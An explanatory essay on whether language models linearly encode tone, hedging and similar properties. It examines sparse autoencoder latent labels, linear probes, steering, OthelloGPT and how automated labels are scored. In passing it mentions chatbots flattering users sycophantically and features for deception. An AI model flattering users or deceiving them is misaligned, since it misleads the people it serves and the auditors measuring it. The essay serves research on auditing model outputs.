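# Are tone, hedging and other abstract properties of text linearly encoded in language models? The evidence from sparse autoencoder labels

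## What is claimed, and what was observed?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They partly represent topic, so the numbers for a passage about bridges differ systematically from those for a passage about tax. Researchers also expect them to represent how a text is written, such as its tone, its hedging (wording that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim) or its style of reasoning. A stronger version of this view is that models encode such properties *linearly*, which means, roughly, that each property can be estimated from a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant.

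Some of the evidence for the view comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of components. A second language model usually writes a short label for each component, and many of the labels name tones, hedges and styles. The model under study may well encode these properties, and encode them linearly, but concluding this from the labels requires several further inferences.

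### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and outputs a revised list. The list for one token at one layer is called the *activation*, written x, and in a large model it has thousands of numbers. The activation also depends on the text before the token, so "fine" has different activations in a furious letter and a weather forecast.

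An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single number. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, projecting a token's activation (2, −1, 3) onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 3.6. A token with the activation (1, 2, 0) gets only 0.6. If the result were reliably high for hedged text and low for unhedged text, the direction could be used to measure hedging.

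*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses that give reason to expect such directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, using the fact that a high-dimensional space can hold a great many directions almost at right angles to one another.

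### Sparse autoencoders

If both hypotheses hold, the natural task is to find the directions, and nobody has a list of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for them without one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it with two equations. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list a:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

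x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry of a belongs to one *latent*, a single component of the SAE's dictionary. The encoder computes the entry by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with one row of W_enc as the weights, and adding a constant from b_enc. The function σ then cuts off low values, in a common design by replacing negative values with zero. With the toy direction above as weights and a constant of −1.5, the latent's values on the two tokens would be 2.1 and 0, so it is active on the first and inactive on the second. Each latent also has a second direction, a column of W_dec, which the decoder uses to rebuild the activation. The decoder multiplies each of these directions by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds the constants in b_dec to get the rebuilt activation x̂.

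An SAE has more latents than x has numbers. Left free to use them all at once, it could more or less copy the activation through and teach nobody anything, so training also pushes it to use few. Templeton and colleagues minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The left-hand term charges for errors in rebuilding, the right-hand term charges for every active latent, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilding is approximate. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary altogether.

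The SAE that matters most here is smaller, with 65,536 latents, of which 121 are active on average, or about one in 540. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained it on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using a large collection of chatbot conversations.

An SAE is trained without labels, so its latents are at first identified only by number. A language model typically writes each label afterwards by comparing passages where the latent is active with passages where it is not. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for 61,521 of Goodfire's latents.

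### What "abstract" and "non-semantic" mean

An *abstract property* here is a feature of how a text is written or behaves, as opposed to its topic. For example, "The museum closes at five", "I think the museum probably closes at five" and "The museum closes at five, because who would want to see a museum after work?" all give the same closing time, but the first is flat, the second hedges and the third is sarcastic. Register and reasoning style are also abstract properties, and so is a chatbot's habit of getting stuck in a loop. Jiang and colleagues also speak of implicit properties, which they define as "properties that are not stated but present in the text". The sarcasm in the third sentence is implicit in this sense, because the speaker never says they are being sarcastic.

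Some of the literature calls these properties "non-semantic", which can mislead. Hedging is non-semantic only in the loose sense that it is not about the topic. To a linguist, hedging is part of a sentence's meaning, and so part of semantics, because it changes what the speaker is committed to. If a visitor finds a museum locked at half past four, they can fault someone who said flatly that it would be open, while someone who only said it was probably open has an excuse.

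"Abstract" also has another meaning. When Templeton and colleagues report "highly abstract features", they mean in part that a single feature (their word for a latent) can respond to the same concept across languages, or in images as well as text. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the SAE on text alone. That feature is impressively general, but it is still about an object rather than a manner of writing. Other features from the same work do concern manner. Willison, in a note on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, highlights features for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. Labels of this kind therefore existed before anyone cited them as evidence about abstract properties in general.

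### The hypothesis and the observation

The observation comes from *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (August 2025), an earlier post by the same researchers about the Goodfire work. They wanted to analyse text rather than a model's internals. They ran each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded each latent's highest value on any token, and used these values to describe the text. The reader model need not be the one that wrote the text.

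Such descriptions can be used for search. Many search tools rely on a *dense embedding*, a single vector for a whole text, made by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Dense embeddings are good at finding texts on a topic, but Jiang, Sun and colleagues wanted to find texts by tone, formatting or reasoning style. In their post, they give two reasons why an SAE might help. They expected modern language models to encode these abstract properties, and they wrote that "empirically many SAE latent labels correspond to abstract concepts".

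The expectation is about models, but the observation is about labels. The remark gives no count to support "many" and no rule for deciding which labels qualify. This matters little in context, because Jiang, Sun and colleagues use the remark only to motivate an experiment on search, and a search tool can be useful even if its latents detect tone through a few telltale words. The remark would need more support to serve as evidence for a hypothesis about what language models encode.

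They also write "encode" rather than "linearly encode". The linearity comes from the SAE. Each latent is a weighted sum plus a constant, followed by a cutoff, so a latent that accurately tracked hedging would be a linear reading of hedging. An SAE can find only properties that can be read this way, and Templeton and colleagues say that their approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis. If a model encoded irony nonlinearly, the dictionary might contain no irony latent, or might spread irony over latents with different labels. A list of labels can therefore support the claim that particular properties are linearly readable, but it cannot show that linear encoding is the rule, because exceptions would not appear on the list.

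The full paper followed in December 2025 and went on to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues still describe SAEs as a way to approximate the embeddings of language models, "which we expect to contain abstract properties", but they omit the post's observation about many labels. The omission need not be a retraction, since researchers cut sentences for many reasons. They instead give individual cases, such as a latent with the label "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", and conclude that latents "can directly encode the queried property". A handful of cases is a different kind of evidence from a general pattern among the labels, and the post remains the source for the general pattern.

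### One label: polite hedging

One latent in the post is labeled "Polite hedging phrases used to soften or introduce statements". Jiang, Sun and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite 500 chatbot responses in thirteen tones, then looked for latents that were active in more of the rewritten responses than of the originals. For the safety-conscious tone, the polite-hedging latent showed the third-largest difference, behind latents for ethical concerns and safety warnings and for setting boundaries around inappropriate content.

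This result makes sense, since cautious chatbots do tend to hedge. But it does not yet test the label, because nobody had sorted the responses into hedged and unhedged ones, and because the tone under study was caution about harm, which can be blunt ("Do not mix these chemicals").

Even a perfectly accurate label of this sort would not describe hedging exactly. It refers to phrases rather than a manner of speaking, and it includes phrases that merely "introduce" a statement, which need not lower the speaker's commitment to it. It also leaves out the many hedges that are not polite, such as "no idea, might be rubbish".

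### From the label to the hypothesis

To get from labels like this one to the claim that language models linearly encode abstract properties, four things have to be true.

1. The label is accurate. The latent is active where a text contains polite hedging, and inactive where it does not. These are two separate requirements, and Templeton and colleagues report that it is harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on *all* the text that fits its description than to check the text on which it does activate. Labels do go wrong: the post mentions a "black holes" latent that simply activates on the token "black".

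2. The latent follows the property and not its usual words. Hedging tends to arrive with cue words such as "perhaps" and "might". A latent that only detected "perhaps" would look like a hedging latent in most samples of text, and could easily earn the label. The difference shows in sentences that separate the two. "The word 'perhaps' has seven letters" contains the cue and hedges nothing, while "I wouldn't bet the house on it" hedges without the cue.

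3. The latent reflects something the model learned. An SAE is itself a trained network, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the latents it finds depend on its training data. Text is full of regularities before any language model has touched it. A hedging latent might owe its existence to those regularities, which would survive in the activations even of a model that had learned nothing about hedging.

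4. What holds for the labelled properties holds for abstract properties in general. The labels cover only those properties that happened to get a latent and a readable description. Goodfire's SAE learned from chatbot conversations, where polite qualification is everywhere, so a latent for polite hedging is about the least surprising thing it could contain. It tells us little about understatement in court judgments or irony in novels.

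If the polite-hedging latent is accurate and does not merely track cue words, then a weighted sum of activations at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B can detect polite hedging, at least in text similar to the text on which researchers checked the latent. This would leave open whether the model's training was responsible, and whether sarcasm or reasoning style is encoded the same way. If the latent instead tracks something else, hedging could still be linearly encoded in Llama's activations.

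A property can also be readable from the activations without the model using it. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into the mere existence of features for lying and deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Similarly, a latent may be active whenever the model reads a hedged sentence but play no part when the model writes one.

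### Why the answer matters for searching model outputs

Measuring how often a chatbot hedges or flatters its users involves far more transcripts than a person can read. Another language model can read them, but in the dataset comparisons by Jiang and colleagues, language models working alone used roughly two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method in most settings. Dense embeddings take little compute but tend to return texts about the property rather than texts that have it. In a search for responses stuck in a repetitive loop, a dense embedding returned a passage discussing corrupted context memory, while the SAE method returned a French response that kept repeating itself.

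Labelled latents make it easy to count how often texts show a property, and users can store the values and query them again for another property. The count is reliable only if the latent tracks the property its label names. If a latent labelled "hedging" in fact tracks the word "perhaps", an auditor will count every "perhaps" and miss responses that hedge in unusual ways. A model that replaces its stock hedges with new ones will then appear to have become more confident. Sycophancy is probably even harder to measure, since a chatbot can flatter a user by agreeing with a bad idea in words that would be an ordinary response to a good one.

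Even if a property is linearly encoded, an SAE may not have a good latent for it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) cites large-scale evaluations by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, in which SAEs failed to outperform simple baselines at detecting concepts and steering models. Hedging and sycophancy are known concepts, so an auditor who can collect examples of each can train a linear classifier directly on the activations, without consulting SAE labels. Whether the classifier works depends on how the model encodes the property, not on how anyone has labelled a latent.

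## What would show that a property is linearly encoded?

Researchers often call a property "linearly encoded" without saying what evidence would count against that description. A hedging classifier that gets 80% of sentences right could be a success or a failure, depending on the sentences and on what its makers claimed beforehand. Researchers should be able to derive that claim from the linear representation hypothesis, but its usual wording, that networks represent features as directions in activation space, can be read in two ways that require very different evidence.

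### Strong and weak forms

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from the weak form, that some are. Smith thinks the weak form has considerable evidence behind it but the strong form is speculative, and that finding more linear features does little to establish the strong form. For instance, a chess-playing network might move its knights legally by using a collection of heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule.

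One clear counterexample refutes the strong form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. These counterexamples don't refute the weak form, which claims only that some properties are linearly encoded. The weak form is also hard to support in general, because evidence that a model encodes sentiment linearly is not evidence about irony, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Results can also change with the test. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test (man is to woman as king is to what?) and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

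Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, including SAEs. Using SAE labels as evidence for the hypothesis therefore risks circular reasoning.

### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true and to ask about one feature at a time. Whoever makes the claim has to fix the model, the layer, the texts, and a rule y(x) that gives the right answer for each text x. They also have to fix a loss ℓ, which scores each error, and a tolerance ε. The claim then has two parts, which Lee and colleagues call *formation* and *use*. Writing emb(x) for the activation, formation holds if there are weights W and a constant b such that

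E[ ℓ( W·emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where E is the average over the chosen texts. For hedging, the model might be Llama 3.3 70B, the activation the one at layer 50 on the last token of each sentence, and the texts chatbot responses that human raters have sorted into hedged and plain. If a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs 0 and ε is 0.05, the claim is that some weighted sum plus a constant sorts at least 95% of such sentences correctly. That could easily turn out to be false, which is the attraction. The 0.05 is a choice, though, and a property that passes at 0.1 may fail at 0.05, so in practice linear encoding comes in degrees.

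To test whether a model uses an encoding, a researcher alters the activation and runs the rest of the model. If the output changes as it would if the property itself were different, the model uses the encoding. A classifier trained on activations cannot establish this alone, however accurate it is, because it doesn't test how the activations affect the output.

### Two small examples

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with hedged texts at (2, 1) and (3, 0) and plain texts at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The simplest way to look for a direction is to subtract the average plain activation from the average hedged one. The averages are (2.5, 0.5) for hedged texts and (0.5, 0.5) for plain texts, so the *difference-in-means direction* is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. Projecting the hedged texts onto (1, 0) gives 2 and 3, and projecting the plain texts gives 0 and 1. A threshold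 of 1.5, halfway between the projected averages, separates the two groups without error, so formation holds for these four texts.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns its weights and constant from labelled examples, so it can use any direction that separates them. Here it could use (1, 0) with the constant −1.5 and do equally well.

*Steering* tests use. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

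x′ = x + αv

Adding (2, 0) to the plain text at (0, 1) moves it to (2, 1), where a hedged text was. If the model now hedges, the direction affects its output. If it still doesn't hedge, hedging may be readable at this layer without affecting the output, though steering a real model can also fail for other reasons.

The labelled examples usually come in contrasting pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, take the difference in activation within each pair of prompts, rescale it so that no pair dominates, and add up the results. They avoid pairs of single words, which some earlier theory depends on. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and playing-card rank, and the falsehood of "The earth is flat" doesn't lie in any single word. Some hedged sentences can be paired by changing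 "might" to "will", but "I wouldn't bet the house on it" has no one-word opposite.

Suppose a layer processes four sentences about the museum. The layer's first number is 0 if a sentence contains a word of doubt and 2 if it contains a word of certainty. The second number is 0 if the sentence has no negation and 2 if it has one.

| Sentence | Activation | Hedged? |
|---|---|---|
| "I doubt the museum is open" | (0, 0) | yes |
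| "I'm not sure the museum is open" | (2, 2) | yes |
| "I don't doubt the museum is open" | (0, 2) | no |
| "I'm sure the museum is open" | (2, 0) | no |

The hedged and plain sentences both average (1, 1), so the difference between the averages is (0, 0) and gives no direction. A linear probe can't fully separate them either. If a readout w·x + b were positive on both hedged sentences and negative on both plain ones, its values on each pair would sum to w·(2, 2) + 2b. That sum would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The best linear probe classifies three of the four sentences correctly.

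Hedging can still be detected from the activations, because the product (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) is 1 for the hedged sentences and −1 for the plain ones. If a later layer computed that product and stored it as a third number, hedging would be linearly encoded in that layer, so a claim that a property is linearly encoded has to include the layer.

A two-dimensional example hides the risk of overfitting, because real activations have thousands of dimensions. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate the texts by label, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of linear encoding only if it is measured on texts the probe was not trained on.

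### Reading a property and writing it

The difference-in-means direction and the probe's weights were the same in the example with four separable texts, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats them as different kinds of object. The paper describes a family of linear representation hypotheses, in which a feature may be a constant displacement between activations, something that a weighted sum recovers, one term in a sum that makes up the activation, or a subspace of several dimensions. A difference in means is a displacement, while probe weights are the coefficients of a weighted sum used to read the feature from an activation.

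A change of units affects the difference in means and the probe weights in opposite ways. If we multiply the first number of every activation by ten, the difference in means goes from (2, 0) to (20, 0), but the probe weights have to go from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues object that researchers store both as lists of the same length, compare them by angle and swap one for the other without stating the geometry that would justify this.

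*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes *linear representation* from *linear accessibility*. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of their vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature is linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers its value. Suppose that hedging adds (1, 0) to an activation and politeness adds (1, 1). A blunt plain text is then at (0, 0), a blunt hedged text at (1, 0), a polite plain text at (1, 1) and a polite hedged text at (2, 1). The difference in means between hedged and plain texts is (1, 0), which is exactly what hedging adds, so it is the right vector for steering. However, projecting onto that vector doesn't reliably detect hedging, because the blunt hedged text and the polite plain text both project to 1. The weights (1,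 −1) do detect it, giving 1 for both hedged texts and 0 for both plain ones.

An SAE latent reads from the model's activations with its encoder row and writes to the reconstruction with its decoder direction, and the two vectors need not match. The difference between reading and writing may also help to explain a result that Nguyen and Leng cite, in which probe weights steered a model towards truthfulness much less well than activation differences did.

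A property can also be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. If at most k of m features are present at once, the number of dimensions an unrestricted decoder needs to recover them grows roughly in proportion to k. Garg and colleagues prove that for a linear decoder, the number grows roughly with k². A model with limited dimensions could therefore store tone as a direction that no weighted sum of its activations recovers accurately.

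### Why expect linearity at all?

Next-token prediction gives one reason. Whether a passage is hedged affects which words are likely to follow, so a model that predicts words well has some use for the information. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, turn this into a theorem. They treat text as the product of hidden variables z₁, z₂ and so on, such as tense, sentiment or topic, and show that a trained model's representation f(x) of a context x is approximately

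f(x) ≈ A·[ log p(z₁|x); log p(z₂|x); … ] + b

Here p(z₁|x) is the probability of each value of z₁ given the context, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. The representation is a linear mixture of the concepts' log probabilities.

The theorem has three conditions. The vectors the model uses to score next tokens must be varied enough to span the space. The context must almost completely determine the hidden variables. Swapping one next token for another must change the probabilities of the hidden variables only slightly. Although Liu and colleagues call their assumptions mild, the second condition suits tense better than irony, because even careful readers can doubt whether a text is ironic.

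The theorem also concerns the vector at the very end of the network, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, whereas Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50, well before the end. Experiments tend to find linear structure most clearly in intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. A linear mixture also can't always be unmixed linearly, and Liu and colleagues point out that many solutions fit when there are more concepts than dimensions. All this makes it reasonable to look for linear tone directions.

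### What an accurate latent would prove

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active on every hedged text and no others. Its value is σ(w·x + b), where w is its encoder row and b is its bias. If σ is the usual ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, then w·x + b is positive for every hedged text and zero or negative for the rest. So w and b give a linear probe with no errors, and formation holds with W = w and ε = 0. If the latent is wrong on 3% of texts, formation holds with ε = 0.03.

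This result does not depend on who wrote the label, how well the SAE reconstructs the activation or what the other latents do. It also answers the worry about circularity, since anyone can check the latent's accuracy on hedged and plain texts without assuming the hypothesis. In *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents on each token, whether a latent is active does depend on the other latents, as the definitions in *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) show. For these SAEs, the argument applies to the latent's value before the TopK step, with a fixed threshold.

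If a sparse autoencoder has no latent for a property, we can't conclude anything about whether the property is linearly encoded. The autoencoder may never learn a latent for a property that accounts for little of the activation, even if a linear probe could read that property perfectly.

An SAE can also make a non-linear encoding look linear, because it returns only directions. In the museum example, a latent with encoder row (1, 1) and constant −3 is active only on "I'm not sure the museum is open", and a latent with row (−1, −1) and constant 1 is active only on "I doubt the museum is open". Both could fairly be labelled "hedging", and neither is ever active on a plain sentence. The dictionary would then have two hedging latents at a layer where hedging is not linearly encoded. Each is an accurate linear readout of something narrower than hedging, which only shows up in hedged sentences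 where the latent is inactive.

Going from tokens to documents adds another complication, because Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, which is not a weighted sum. Consider two texts of two tokens each, where w·x + b is 3 and then −3 in the first text and 0 on both tokens in the second. Applied to the averaged activations, this readout gives 0 for both texts, but the maximum is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. Taking the maximum also magnifies small error rates. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will be active somewhere in about 39% of 500-token responses that lack the property.

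The latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot take negative values, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits any scale with two poles. A single direction could run from assertive to hedged, but an ordinary SAE needs a separate latent for each end, or it fails to represent one of them. Their design keeps the values of largest magnitude, positive or negative, and they show one of its latents taking positive values on "man" and negative values on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. An ordinary SAE may therefore produce two abstract labels for one encoded scale, such as "tentative wording" and "emphatic wording", and anyone counting labels will count that scale twice. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), however, builds the restriction into its hypothesis by defining features as quantities that are never negative. Under that definition, tentative and emphatic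 wording would be two features.

### How a probe can score well for the wrong reason

If an accurate latent is a kind of probe, it has the same problems as other probes, including memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag belongs to each word.

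| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. The two probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network does nearly as well on the control task, where there is no grammar to find. The linear probe is much more selective, though its 71.2% accuracy on the control task still reflects a lot of memorised vocabulary. A hedging probe would need to memorise far less, since a few words such as "perhaps" and "might" would identify much of the hedging.

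Besides relying on particular words, a probe can score well by detecting position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. To check for this, the paper uses a control that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the control. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, the average margin was about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. If chatbots tend to hedge in their opening sentences, a hedging probe needs the same control.

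*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property (selectivity is how much better a probe does on real labels than on random ones). That standard seems too weak for tone. Random labels correlate with nothing in the text, so the comparison can reveal memorisation but not whether the probe detects hedging or just a word that often goes with it, such as "perhaps". *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

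Text that breaks the correlation between a property and its surface cues helps separate the two. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that identify which capabilities a user's request calls for. They were right on 94.0% of ordinary requests but only 60.5% of requests with misleading surface cues. The accuracy of a classifier using only word counts fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. So the probes depended on surface cues more than their accuracy on ordinary requests suggested, but they also picked up information that the word counts lacked.

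A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through networks with random weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the original numbers almost perfectly. They prefer a stricter standard, which is that the property must account for most of the variation in the activations. Hedging would be very unlikely to meet it, because thousands of other properties also affect a language model's activations, and their tests on real networks used image models. A simpler check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

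### How the definition decides the answer

The best-known reversal in this field concerns OthelloGPT, a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, players place black and white discs and capture their opponent's discs by flipping them. The model was never shown a board, but *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from its activations and that linear probes did poorly. This seemed to be clear evidence that the model encoded the board non-linearly.

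Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They asked whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move, rather than whether it was black, white or empty.

| Probe | Earliest activations | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
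| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely colour for a square is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear colour probes had achieved little. A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%, so the architecture alone does not explain the success with "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for these new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

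The colour probes failed because colour depends on a combination of ownership and turn. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. No line separates the museum sentences for the same reason, since hedging there depended on a combination of doubt and negation. Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the probe directions. They added these directions to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it.

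Tone can be defined in at least as many ways as the state of an Othello disc. A model might encode how hedged a sentence is, or how hedged it is compared with what the evidence warrants or with how the same speaker usually talks. A probe for one of these could succeed where a probe for another fails. But researchers could also protect the weak hypothesis from refutation by redefining the property whenever a probe fails, so a new definition needs to be justified and tested. Nanda and colleagues used a definition that made sense for a model whose task was to find legal moves, and they tested it on 1,000 new games and by intervening on the model. A researcher who tried fifty definitions of hedging and reported only the one that was linearly encoded would have much weaker evidence.

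## How does a latent get its label?

Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" and "yours" before they looked for those properties in OthelloGPT. An SAE latent is found first and described afterwards, so whether "Polite hedging phrases used to soften or introduce statements" is a good description of its latent depends a lot on the passages and instructions given to the labelling model.

### Ten documents with the latent, ten without

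To label a latent, Jiang and colleagues collect ten documents in which it is active and ten in which it isn't. They put double angle brackets around every token where the latent's value is above zero, and give all twenty documents to a language model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model has to find a property present in the active documents and absent from the others. It returns a short label and a one-sentence description.

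Suppose the active documents contain "The museum is closed, «I'm afraid»" and "You «may want to» call ahead", and the inactive ones are recipes and computer code. The labels "polite hedging phrases", "polite phrases" and "customer-service language" all fit these documents. Distinguishing between them would require an inactive document that, for example, is polite without hedging or hedges rudely. If one inactive document in twenty were such a counterexample, a random sample of ten would contain none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

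Jiang and colleagues say they follow *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper used 40 active passages of 32 tokens each, listed how strongly the latent was active on each marked token, and included no inactive passages. (*Group-SAE* (2024) also uses ten active and ten inactive passages, but keeps the 32-token length.) Paulo and colleagues expected such short passages to miss latents that respond to longer stretches of text, which is a problem for tone and reasoning style. Whole documents should help, but ten active documents have many more things they might share by coincidence.

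Most of the labels behind the original observation, including the one about polite hedging, came from Goodfire, not from this prompt. Goodfire had already produced them by running automated labelling on a large set of chatbot conversations. Jiang and colleagues relabelled latents only for particular experiments. In one experiment, on role-play, they relabelled a latent that Goodfire had labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". The new label was about giving agency to inanimate settings and objects. The latent itself had not changed, and both labels may be partly right.

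### Instructions that favour a general description

Jiang and colleagues instruct the labelling model "NOT [to] restrict your understanding to just those marked tokens" and to read the text before them as well. The earlier text matters because a latent that is active on a full stop may be responding to the sentence that just ended. But the instruction also lets the model ignore the words on which the latent is active and describe the mood of the passage.

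The prompt also includes an instruction to give, where possible, "a unified property that isn't just a list of properties". Suppose a latent is active only on "perhaps", "I'm afraid" and "you may want to". The accurate label would be that list. A model following this instruction will probably write something like "polite hedging", which also covers hundreds of phrases on which the latent is never active. But the prompt also includes two requests for the most specific description possible, so not all of its instructions encourage abstract labels.

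Paulo and colleagues show their labelling model a worked example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The label given in the example is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The phrases are clearly idioms, but three snippets are weak evidence of positive sentiment, and a model that imitates the example will learn to add a tone when it labels a list of phrases.

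It is hard to say how much any of this changes the labels. The nearest evidence is in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for which Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated a latent. In preliminary experiments, they also gave the model an automated description of the latent, and the new passages then activated it less often. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were "sometimes overly general and imprecise". They did not measure this, and a label can be too general without being about style. A proper test would label the same latents with and without the instructions to generalise, then compare both sets of labels on new text.

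### What a label score measures

A label score measures how well a label predicts where its latent is active. In each of the three common versions, a second language model, called the scoring model, reads the label and some passages, then predicts the latent's behaviour on those passages from the label alone.

| Score | Task for the scoring model | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent is active on each token | Usually, passages where the latent is inactive |
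| Detection | Pick out the passages in which the latent is active | Which tokens it is active on |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones | Whether the label picks out the right kind of passage |

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, the oldest scoring method, in 2023 for single neurons. The score is the correlation between the activations predicted from the label and the actual activations. Researchers have traditionally run simulation only on passages where the latent is active. The label "expressions of doubt" could then score well for a latent that responds only to polite doubt, because nobody would check it on rude doubt.

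Detection and fuzzing do include inactive passages and are at least five times cheaper, but their scores for the same label can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words like "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to further information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since a scoring model can easily tell whether the marked word is a linking verb, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The part of the label about tone did not help the scoring model find the right passages.

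A label about web addresses with query parameters also scored 0.97 on fuzzing, but only 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could recognise a web address but not the part where the latent was active. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. In their main setting, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

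When a label gets a middling score, the errors can also be mostly of one kind, where the scoring model fails to recognise from the label that a latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians close to those of Paulo and colleagues, but also splits the errors into two kinds. When the scoring model predicted from a label that a latent would be active, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the cases where the latent was active.

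When a test has as many active passages as inactive ones, a label can score highly even if the latent is inactive on most of the text that fits the label. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, although most of their latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a label lets the scoring model classify 90% of both kinds correctly, for a score of 0.9. In a collection of 100,000 passages where the latent is active in 100, the scoring model would pick out 90 active passages and 9,990 inactive ones, so about 99% of the passages it picked out would be inactive.

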